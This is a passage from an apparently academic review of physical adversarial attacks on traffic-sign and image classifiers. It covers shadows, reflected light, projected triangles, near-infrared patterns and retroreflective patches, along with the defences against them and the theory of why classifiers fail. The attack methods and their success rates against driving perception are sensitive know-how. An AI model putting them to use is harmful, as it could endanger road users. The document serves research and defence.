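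Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, use a bright circle defined by three numbers, its radius and the two coordinates of its centre. Light also changes the saturation of a sign's red areas and reflects off its black lettering, so they trained a network to imitate these effects on a given sign. Their search changes each number slightly, measures the effect on the classifier's error, and steps in the direction that raises the error fastest. If the error hardly changes in any direction, the search restarts with a different circle.

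In both attacks, the attacker controls a nuisance parameter d with only three or six entries.

### Shadows

Zhong and colleagues attacked one network trained on LISA's 16 most common classes and another trained on GTSRB. With shadows of average darkness, the search changed the predicted label for 98.23% of the LISA images and 90.47% of the GTSRB images. Paler shadows, which left 70% of the lightness, succeeded on 73% of the LISA images and 67% of the GTSRB images. Shadows with nine corners succeeded on more than 97% of the images in both datasets, but they look less like ordinary shadows.

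The team also cast shadows on real signs and filmed them with a moving camera. To make the shadow robust, they optimised it over random changes in brightness, perspective and blur (expectation over transformation). Outdoors, the classifier misclassified an American 25 mph sign in all 220 frames, and labelled it "35" in 95.91% of them, so a vote across frames would not have corrected the error. In a dark stairwell, with a torch in place of the sun, it misclassified four speed limit signs in 95% to 100% of frames. However, the team drew the box around the outdoor sign by hand in every frame, so the test excluded any detector errors. They report no distances or viewing angles.

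A shadow that leaves the sign readable and is equally common on all signs is a nuisance under both definitions. Whether it looks natural depends on its surroundings. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), which proposes an infrared laser attack, objects that people can notice a shadow that doesn't fit its surroundings. A classifier that receives only the cropped sign can't compare the shadow with those surroundings.

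As a defence, Zhong and colleagues retrained both networks with a random shadow on each training image. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 59% on LISA and from 90% to 74% on GTSRB, and successful attacks took several times as many queries. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped by less than 0.1 percentage points. However, the search still found a harmful shadow for most images. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that training on random rotations did little to improve worst-case accuracy.

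### Reflected sunlight and torchlight

Hsiao and colleagues tested two networks on each dataset and split the images into bright and dark ones, which they call day and night. GTSRB contains no night driving, so its "night" images are dark daytime ones. With 400 queries, the light spot fooled the networks on 72% to 87% of bright images and 90% to 99% of dark ones.

They attribute the higher success rate on dark GTSRB images to the lack of night scenes in that dataset's training data, and say that LISA, which has many night scenes, does not show this trend. But for one of the two LISA networks, the success rate rose from 76.5% on bright images to 99.2% on dark ones, so missing training data can't be the whole explanation.

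Outside the laboratory, the team reflected sunlight onto four campus signs by day and shone a torch on the same signs at night. All four attacks worked in both conditions. Four signs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the paper gives no breakdown by distance or angle.

*RFLA* (2023), another reflected-light attack, succeeded on every GTSRB stop sign tested. On LISA, its success rate rose from 68.5% with triangles of light to 97.5% with hexagons. In physical tests on three general image classifiers, the attack succeeded 81.25% of the time with sunlight and 87.5% with a torch.

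Hsiao and colleagues warn that harmful light could occur without an attacker, for example when a building reflects the sun or a car's own headlights reflect off a sign. Such light is clearly a natural nuisance, but the round spot used in the attack is less clearly one. At 120 queries the spot beat a triangle on LISA, 63% to 30%, and the team suggests that perfect circles may work well because they are rare in the training data. If so, the attack partly relies on the spot being unusual. The triangle also has more parameters to search with the same number of queries, which could contribute to the difference.

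Hsiao and colleagues tried four defences, and only adversarial training helped much. Compressing the image, randomly resizing and padding it, or cleaning it with another network changed the attack's success rate by at most 6 percentage points in either direction. Adversarial training with light spots reduced it from 61–82% to 12–21%. That is a larger drop than Zhong and colleagues achieved with random shadows, but the attacks differ, and Hsiao and colleagues allowed only 120 queries in this test.

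### Projected colours and lasers

Coloured projections and laser lines are much less likely to occur by chance. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) groups them with shadows and infrared spots as "light patches" and uses the same objective for all of them, which is to find a change δ that raises the classifier's error while a norm penalty keeps δ small. But a laser line needs only a few numbers, such as position and angle, while a projector can set thousands of points separately. A detailed projection is therefore closer to a pixel perturbation delivered as light. Although it isn't ordinary lighting, it can still be a nuisance under the oracle's definition.

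In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked images with a half-transparent coloured triangle. Nine parameters set its position, size, colour and corner angles, and the largest triangle allowed covers about 5% of a square image. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them, searched for the most harmful settings. Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs of everyday objects, not traffic signs, and ran earlier attacks on the same images. One of these, from *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), optimises several light sources together and aims for realistic illumination.

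| Accuracy after attack (%) | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Natural light spot | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Several light sources | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Coloured triangle | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The light spot, which fooled sign classifiers on most images, lowered these models' accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, and the shadow lowered it by 3 to 16. Large models trained on varied photographs may be robust to ordinary light and shade. Alternatively, a spot or shadow may hide less of what identifies a bear or a bicycle than of what identifies a sign. Signs are flat and simple, and Hsiao and colleagues designed the light spot for them. Running all four attacks on sign photographs, against both CLIP and a sign classifier, would distinguish between the two explanations.

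The coloured triangle also affected models that answer questions about images. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of correct answers from 68% to 24%, while the shadow lowered it by one point and the natural light spot did not change it. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current commercial systems.

Zhao and colleagues also projected triangles onto real objects. The physical attack was weaker on OpenAI CLIP than on EVA-CLIP or OpenCLIP, even though OpenAI CLIP had the lowest accuracy in the digital test. Success in a digital attack therefore does not reliably predict which model is most vulnerable to real light.

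### Infrared light

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. An infrared filter blocks this light, but some manufacturers leave the filter out because it reduces performance in low light. In images from a camera without one, an infrared pattern appears as a red, purple or magenta mark.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, divide the sign image into a grid of 256 squares and choose which squares the infrared light reaches. A grid allows far more patterns than a triangle or circle. This makes targeted attacks possible, which Zhong and colleagues could not carry out with shadows. In digital tests, the attack made a GTSRB classifier classify a stop sign as a chosen speed limit in up to 76% of cases, and a LISA classifier in up to 98%.

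They then projected ten patterns for each type of attack onto real signs. Every pattern worked indoors with the camera 4 metres from the sign. The average success rate was above 90% at almost all camera positions between 4 and 9 metres, with viewing angles from 10 to 27 degrees. When they drove past the signs at 30 km/h, the classifier gave the attacker's intended result in 84% to 98% of frames.

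In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler pattern, either an infrared disc or two sectors of a disc, on a display mounted in front of the sign. They used a digital simulation to find the most harmful position. They tested 12 models, including detectors, on a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign at distances of 5 to 20 metres.

At 5 metres, most of the models still recognised the stop sign, but at 15 and 20 metres the attack worked on most of them in nearly every frame. Faster R-CNN failed only at 20 metres, and only with the two sectors. In an indoor car park, at speeds of up to 10 km/h, seven classifiers misread the 30 km/h sign in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run.

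Kühr and colleagues point out that a car has little time to react if it first recognises an attacked stop sign at 5 metres.

The two definitions of nuisance are harder to apply to infrared. Nobody normally shines infrared patterns at signs, so on ordinary roads the patterns carry no information about the label and trivially meet the statistical definition. Whether they meet the oracle's definition depends on whether the panel views the sign from the roadside or in the camera image. The sign looks unaltered from the roadside, but the camera image shows a bright disc over part of it. The panel could probably still identify a stop sign in the image from its octagonal outline. On the 30 km/h sign, the largest display covers much of the face, and if it hides the number, the panel can't tell the speed limit from the image.

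The classifiers' most common wrong label was "no vehicles", a sign that in Germany is a red ring around an empty white centre. A speed limit sign with its number washed out looks much like that. Some of these attacks may therefore have succeeded because the image lost information, rather than because the classifiers lacked invariance. A panel of people could check this by labelling the camera images.

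A simple hardware defence against infrared attacks is to put an infrared filter on the camera, which cut the success rate from 100% to zero in Kühr and colleagues' test. They also wrote software to detect the colour fringe around a saturated infrared spot. It detected between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images. Zimmer and colleagues designed a detector for their own projected patterns. Its F1-score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was up to 99%.

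Other attacks use patterns that appear only under a particular light. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack with fluorescent ink that appears under an ultraviolet lamp. Its success rate at hiding signs from YOLOv3 fell from 92% to 31% as surrounding light rose from 200 to 3,000 lux. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) covers retroreflective patches, which send light back towards its source. In a user study, people rated these patches 2.04 on a five-point scale of unnaturalness, close to the 1.81 for unaltered signs, while earlier attacks scored at least 3.69. The patches succeeded at least 60% of the time on two commercial cars, compared with the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured for older sticker and poster attacks.

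### Comparison with random light

Hsiao and colleagues' warning implies that light attacks exploit classifiers' weakness to ordinary changes in lighting. If so, lighting sampled at random from real roads should often cause the same errors, and the average error under that lighting would be high, as well as the worst-case error measured with attacks.

The average error is low under the lighting already present in the datasets. Hsiao and colleagues' four networks classified between 91.5% and 99.9% of images correctly before any attack. But these images contain few sharp shadows or bright spots, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how often a random shadow or bright spot would cause an error.

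None of the shadow or visible-light studies described here reports that rate. Zhong and colleagues removed images that were very dark or already in shadow, though the classifiers' accuracy on the shadowed ones would have given a useful first estimate. Hsiao and colleagues mapped the classifier's error for a spot of fixed size at every position on one photograph, but did not report how many positions changed the label. Zhao and colleagues tested no random triangles.

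The number of queries gives some indirect evidence of how often a random shadow causes an error. Successful shadow attacks on LISA took 91 queries on average. That average would fit a 1-in-91 chance of error for each random shadow, but it would also fit a case in which 90% of images are misclassified under the first shadow and the other 10% take about 900 tries each.

The light-spot search took fewer queries. With 40 queries, it fooled one network on 94% of dark GTSRB images. Search methods that rely more on chance did slightly better at first than the guided one, so light spots that fool the network are probably common on dark signs.

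A simulation by Zhong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how precisely a shadow must fall. They fixed a virtual board one metre in front of a German 30 km/h sign and let the sun move its shadow. The classifier misclassified the sign as "80" and then "20" for a total of 2 minutes 45 seconds, and classified it correctly before and after. At an equinox, the sun would move that shadow about 5 centimetres in that time. The shadow was optimised to tolerate small changes, but it still stopped working after a short shift, although other positions on the sign may also cause errors.

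Infrared experiments come closer to a proper control. Zimmer and colleagues' optimised patterns fooled a GTSRB classifier on 90.6% of images in dim light, about twice the rate for randomly placed squares. On 100 stop signs, also in fairly dim light, the search needed only 2.42 queries on average. Since it starts from a random pattern, many early guesses must have worked with little or no optimisation. But a plain infrared spot left the label correct throughout the physical tests, so the classifier was sensitive to a wide range of infrared patterns rather than to infrared light alone.

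Kühr and colleagues deliberately misplaced their display over part of the letter S in "STOP". The table gives the share of frames misclassified when the display showed a full disc.

| Network and position | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, best position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, wrong position | 1% | 5% | 86% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small, best position | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
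| ConvNeXt small, wrong position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 63% |

Up to 10 metres, the attack depends on where the disc is placed. At 20 metres, a poorly placed disc fools ResNet-50 as reliably as a well-placed one, perhaps because the sign is small in the image and the glare covers more of it. With the lights off, both networks classified the sign correctly in every frame, so the display itself did not cause the errors.

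Colour also affects whether an attack works. In a test with visible light, Kühr and colleagues put discs of different colours in front of a stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors in every frame from 5 to 20 metres, while a yellow disc caused none at 5 or 15 metres. Covering part of the sign with a bright disc is therefore not enough to cause errors.

These controls support the claim that sign classifiers fail under many unfamiliar patterns of light, some of which need little or no optimisation. They don't establish that classifiers are fragile under ordinary road lighting, which doesn't include infrared grids or blue discs. The rate of random failures under natural shade and sunlight is still unknown. Researchers could measure it easily by recording the position, shape and darkness of shadows on real signs, applying a thousand of them to each test image, and reporting the share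 that change the label alongside the success rate of the optimised shadow.

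## Whether natural fragility and pixel perturbations have one cause

If classifiers often fail under random changes of light, the same weakness might also explain pixel attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a classifier's mistakes on randomly corrupted images and its mistakes on adversarial ones are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Their evidence mostly concerns random noise. Extended to viewpoint and light, the argument has four steps:

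1. The classifier makes errors under some changes that leave the correct label alone, such as tilt, shadow or noise.
2. Close to any given image, the margin changes roughly in proportion to the change in the image, so the decision boundary is nearly flat.
3. An image has thousands of values. In a space with that many dimensions, the nearest point on a flat boundary is far closer than the points where ordinary changes cross it.
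4. A classifier that errs under ordinary changes therefore also has errors a tiny distance from most images, and an attacker can find them with the gradient.

The experiments on pose and light leave little doubt that the errors exist. It is much less certain whether the decision boundary is flat enough, and whether a result about noise also holds for a tilted sign.

### How far away the nearest error is

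Let g be the gradient of the margin m at an image, and let t be the change in the image per unit of nuisance, such as one degree of rotation. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results gives g·t, the change in the margin per degree. After d degrees the margin is about m + d(g·t). If g·t is negative, the rotated image reaches the decision boundary at

d = m / |g·t|.

If g·t is positive, the same formula holds for rotation in the other direction.

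An attacker who can change pixels directly isn't tied to the direction t. A change δ alters the margin by g·δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of g·δ to ||g|| times ||δ||, where the double bars stand for the L2 norm. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has size

||δ|| = m / ||g||,

and it points directly against the gradient.

In an invented example, the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 4. Each degree of rotation moves the image by 1.5 and cuts the margin by 0.2, so rotation causes an error at 10 degrees, when the image has moved a distance of 15. The smallest pixel perturbation that causes an error has a size of 0.5, which is 30 times smaller.

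The factor of 30 depends only on the angle between the rotation and the gradient. The cosine of that angle is 0.2 / (4 × 1.5), or 1/30, so the two directions are almost perpendicular, which is normal in a space with many dimensions. For a colour crop of 48 by 48 pixels (6,912 values), a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.012 with the gradient. The rotation is nearly three times better aligned than that, but it is still a very inefficient way to reach the boundary.

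Suppose an engineer makes the classifier completely insensitive to small rotations without changing the margin or any other part of the gradient. This removes the part of g that lies along t, which has length 0.2 / 1.5, or about 0.133. The remaining gradient has length √(16 − 0.0178), or about 3.998. The best perturbation therefore grows only from 0.5 to about 0.5003, and the pixel attack works almost exactly as before.

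Each additional nuisance the engineer removes helps only a little. If every nuisance were as well aligned with the gradient as rotation is, and all were perpendicular to each other, the engineer would have to remove 675 of them to double the size of the best perturbation, far more than the six parameters that describe a camera's position and orientation.

A classifier that is sensitive to a nuisance is also vulnerable to pixel changes. If g·t is not zero, then g is not zero either, and the smallest pixel perturbation with the same effect is no larger than the change the nuisance makes. But a classifier can be vulnerable to pixel changes without being sensitive to a particular nuisance, because g can be long even when g·t is zero.

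Both formulas assume a flat boundary, which is more plausible over a distance of 0.5 than over 15. A rotating image follows a curved path through the space of images, and Engstrom and colleagues found many small peaks in the error along that path. An error at 10 degrees may therefore be poor evidence of the margin's slope at zero degrees, which makes the argument weaker for large changes of viewpoint.

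### Errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues avoid this difficulty by studying Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel value. The numbers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the boundary is flat, the noise changes the margin by a random amount that also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ||g||. An error occurs when the margin falls by more than m, so the error rate is

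μ = Φ(−m / (σ||g||)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Since m/||g|| is the distance r to the nearest error, this rearranges to

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the half-space formula, named after the region on one side of a flat boundary. It does not use the margin or the gradient, so one can estimate the distance to the nearest error by adding noise and counting the classifier's mistakes.

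Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with a 1% error rate in noise of σ = 0.1. Because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, from the original, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about one grey level out of 255.

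The number of dimensions causes the difference. With three values instead of 3,072, the nearest error would still be at a distance of 0.23, but a typical noisy copy would be closer, at 0.17.

To compare real networks with the formula, the team found the noise level at which a network misclassified each test image 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally and with added noise, and a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The search can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be smaller.

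The match is looser for individual pictures. On one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. On an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies became "miniature poodle", which implies a distance of 0.246, and the attack found a poodle error at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. The formula can therefore be badly off if it uses the noise errors for only one wrong label.

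The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. For any classifier whose error rate μ in the noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The distance equals this limit when the errors fill a half-space, so a flat boundary is the best case for the defender. All five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the limit, so their noisy images can become much more robust only if the error rate in noise falls. With noise of σ = 0.6, keeping errors more than 5 away from a typical noisy image requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

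The theorem applies to noisy images, but attackers usually start from clean ones. A classifier could be right about every image within a distance of 5.71 from a clean CIFAR-10 picture and wrong about every image beyond that. In noise of σ = 0.1, it would make about 1% errors, and a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from a misclassified image, while the clean picture would be 5.71 from one. Extending the conclusion to clean images requires either a nearly flat boundary or direct measurement.

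Robustness to small pixel changes does not guarantee robustness to large random ones, as Ford and colleagues found with one real network. It was trained adversarially on MNIST digits, and it resists small pixel changes, apparently by pushing each grey value towards black or white. In Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When pepper noise corrupted scattered single pixels at a rate of 20%, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

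Noise is still a useful test of a proposed defence. The team tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing and padding, and none improved accuracy in noise. Adding noise is also much easier than designing a strong attack.

### Noise compared with fog and viewpoint

One objection is that natural changes in a road sign's appearance are not Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise perturbs the image equally in all directions, so its effect depends on the length of the whole gradient g. Fog or a change of viewpoint moves the image along one path, so the effect depends on g·t, the dot product of the gradient and the path's direction t.

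In the invented case, noise of σ = 0.18 moves the 6,912-value crop by 15, as far as the 10-degree rotation does. The noise would cause an error only about 0.3% of the time, whereas the rotation reaches the boundary every time. Training could also make the classifier more robust to pixel perturbations but less robust to rotation. If it halved the length of the gradient but doubled the effect of rotation, the smallest pixel perturbation that causes an error would grow from 0.5 to 1, while rotation would cause an error at 5 degrees instead of 10.

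Real networks show a similar pattern with fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared four CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of simulated image corruptions. One network was trained with Gaussian noise, one adversarially, and one with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations. The team removed brightness and contrast changes from that mixture because the benchmark includes them. Each corruption score is an average over five levels of severity.

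| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it under fog. Fog reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 6 points and the adversarially trained network's by 15, so the latter's lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of the difference between them in fog. The adversarially trained network also scored lower on brightened images, but only because it was less accurate on unaltered images. Brightening barely reduced its accuracy.

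The evidence on contrast changes is less consistent. Ford and colleagues report that at the most severe level, accuracy was 85.7% for an ordinary network and 55.3% for the adversarially trained one. Averaged over all levels, the adversarially trained network scored 77.0% in both their study and Yin and colleagues', but the ordinary network scored 92.2% in the first and 82.3% in the second. The measured harm from adversarial training therefore depends heavily on which ordinary network it is compared with.

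Yin and colleagues explain these differences by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, like a gradual change from light to dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. Networks can use high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. ImageNet networks trained and tested on such detail classified more than 50% of images correctly.

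On this account, noise training and adversarial training make a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on low frequencies, which fog disturbs. To test this, the team added noise only at the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. With high-frequency noise, it did far worse than they did.

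But frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as simulated fog. Training a network on it reduced accuracy under the most severe fog to 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network, and also reduced accuracy in the lightest fog. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their information in the low ones.

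The frequencies of pixel perturbations vary with the network being attacked. The perturbations were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies against the ordinary network but were concentrated in the low frequencies against the adversarially trained one, so filtering out fine detail is not a reliable defence.

These patterns may differ for traffic signs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures a network's sensitivity to each frequency by splitting its gradient into frequencies, and finds that the most sensitive ones depend on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. The same measurement on a sign classifier would show whether it is sensitive at the low frequencies where fog and soft shadows change the image.

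Ford and colleagues accept that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise, and recommend testing defences on the full range of corruptions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) proposes a way to measure each nuisance separately. It defines "natural vulnerabilities" by the average causal effect of an attribute, such as angle or lighting, on a classifier's errors when the true class stays the same. This measure would distinguish a classifier that fails because of low sun from one that fails because signs photographed in low sun are also small or dirty. But it covers only average effects and does not establish how small a pixel perturbation can cause an error.

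### Errors on and off the data manifold

Natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Many researchers picture them as lying on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If a dataset contained only one sign, rotated and shifted, its manifold would have three dimensions, one for the angle and two for the position. Changing the viewpoint moves an image along the manifold, while most pixel perturbations move it off.

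Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether a classifier's errors on the image manifold are related to its errors off it. They built a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Because they generated every image themselves, they knew the manifold exactly.

They first attacked the networks with ordinary pixel perturbations, then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image. The distance back to the manifold was also nearly equal to the size of the perturbation, so the perturbation had left the manifold at almost a right angle. The pixel perturbation and the rotation in the invented case are also nearly perpendicular to each other.

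They then used a natural-variation attack to search for errors on the manifold, changing only the shift, shear, scale and rotation of each letter. Such errors existed but were considerably harder to find. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the networks made fewer ordinary test errors and this attack succeeded less often. The success rate of pixel perturbations barely changed, except in networks with adversarial training.

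If ordinary errors and vulnerability to pixel perturbations had a single cause, more training data should have reduced both, but tests with the pixel attack showed no improvement. Stutz and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different attack limited by the L2 norm and, on photographs of faces, when they measured the average size of a successful perturbation. These results make it less likely that the pixel attack, which could change each value by up to 30% of the full range, was too strong to reveal an improvement.

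Their results don't contradict Ford and colleagues, because Gaussian noise also moves images off the manifold. A FONTS image has 784 values, but its transformations have only six parameters, so less than 1% of the squared length of random noise typically lies in the directions those transformations move the image. The link between noise and pixel perturbations therefore connects two kinds of off-manifold error, and it doesn't show how either relates to errors caused by tilting a sign.

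FONTS contains only flat letters, and Stutz and colleagues controlled every nuisance variable in it. For photographs, they had to approximate the manifold with generative networks. The relationship between test errors and on-manifold errors was weaker on pictures of clothing. Madan and colleagues also found that camera movements inside the training distribution can still cause errors after training on a lot of data. Even so, FONTS is the closest test of the common-cause argument for viewpoint, and its results favour treating natural fragility and vulnerability to pixel perturbations as separate problems.

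### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

Errors lie close to an input when the gradient there is large compared with the margin, but this geometry doesn't explain why training produces such large gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace them to patterns in the data that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

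"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over images x is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every image. A useful, non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

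A small example shows why a classifier would learn to use such a feature. Suppose a clearly visible feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while a faint pattern averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the visible feature is right 84% of the time, and one that combines both optimally is right 99.6% of the time. The second classifier gives the faint pattern 125 times as much weight as the visible feature, because the pattern varies so little within each class. As a result, the smallest change that causes an error on an average image falls from 1 to about 0.06. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it favours the more fragile classifier.

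To find out whether real image datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image with that label. A picture of a frog with an almost invisible change might now be labelled "truck". They trained a new network on these images, which looked mislabelled to people, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

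The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly when the wrong labels were chosen at random. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. In another version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so the visible shapes pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7%. It could only have learned to recognise real trucks from the perturbations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in photographs of trucks.

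This suggests a different common cause, the training objective rather than the shape of the boundary. A network trained to maximise accuracy will use any signal that predicts the label. It may use a faint pixel pattern, which an attacker can reverse, or snow around ice warnings, which misleads it when snow falls on a stop sign. Yin and colleagues explain failures under natural corruption in the same way, giving the example of texture, which weather can easily distort. But because the signals differ, removing the network's dependence on snow would not remove its dependence on the pixel pattern.

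Natural fragility and pixel perturbations might have overlapping causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. If the same holds for road signs, a shadow across one stroke of a letter and a faint pixel change to that stroke could disturb the same feature.

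*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The relabelling experiments show only that these features help with the particular classification task. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit non-robust features.

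### Two kinds of adversarial example

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often adversarial perturbations exploit a quirk of one network rather than a pattern in the data. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation changes the four networks' average output, it probably uses a pattern in the data that all of them learned. If their average output hardly changes, the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network, and the paper calls it an adversarial bug.

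In tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the proportion of bugs fell as the attack got stronger. When the attacker could change each value by up to 3 grey levels, about 40% of successful examples had little effect on the other four networks. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 grey levels and 0.2% at 8. The cut-off for "little effect" is a choice, and Crawford and colleagues note that the two kinds probably form a continuous range.

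Bugs tend to lie in small, sharply bounded pockets of error. A half-space describes such a pocket poorly, and a noise test could miss it because random noise would rarely land there. The half-space formula should therefore work better for perturbations that use shared patterns than for bugs, though Crawford and colleagues did not test this directly.

Reducing one kind of error also did not reduce the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little harm, cut the share of bugs at 3 grey levels from about 40% to 16%. But the smallest perturbation that manipulated a shared pattern stayed at an average L2 norm of 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. There therefore appear to be at least two separate weaknesses to pixel perturbations alone.

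Crawford and colleagues also tested adversarial examples under natural variation. They used a network trained with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, and applied the same kinds of change to already attacked images. Ordinary adversarial examples, with changes of up to 16 grey levels, kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed to fool only that one network kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label.

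These tests show that a network can tolerate small rotations and colour changes and still be vulnerable to pixel perturbations. The tolerance even helps the attacker, because the network keeps giving the wrong label when the perturbed image is rotated slightly or its colours change. However, the tests used tiny photographs and images of house numbers, and the changes were milder than those a car's camera records on the road.

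## How physical attacks keep working as the car moves

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the camera image, often while the viewing angle changes. Both the classifier and the attack must work despite this nuisance variation. Any pattern on the sign changes in appearance along with the sign, so a perturbation that works in one frame may fail in the next.

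### Patterns that work at one distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested how well perturbations work at different distances. They perturbed photographs of stop signs so that the YOLO detector missed them, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were smaller than real signs, these distances were like photographing a real sign from a few metres away.

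At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those perturbed with the most effective attack, which took many small gradient steps. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the perturbation had almost no effect. However, the longer distance is a weak test of the attack because YOLO already missed 72% of the unaltered prints there.

Fine patterns blur with distance. At three times the distance, each camera pixel covers the area that nine pixels covered before. If a pattern randomly raises or lowers each of those nine pixel values by 51 grey levels, their average typically changes by only 17. A pattern made of larger blocks keeps its full strength inside each block.

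Lu and colleagues computed coarser perturbations against a sign classifier, and one of them lowered the detection rate more from farther away. It cut the rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. With only 30 signs, the second drop is from nine detections to two. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at one distance and is weaker at shorter or longer distances.

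Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign, one at a time, and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. These prints were still smaller and blurrier than a real sign, so YOLO did not detect them until the car was closer, whether or not they were perturbed. YOLO rarely misclassified the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would filter out such errors.

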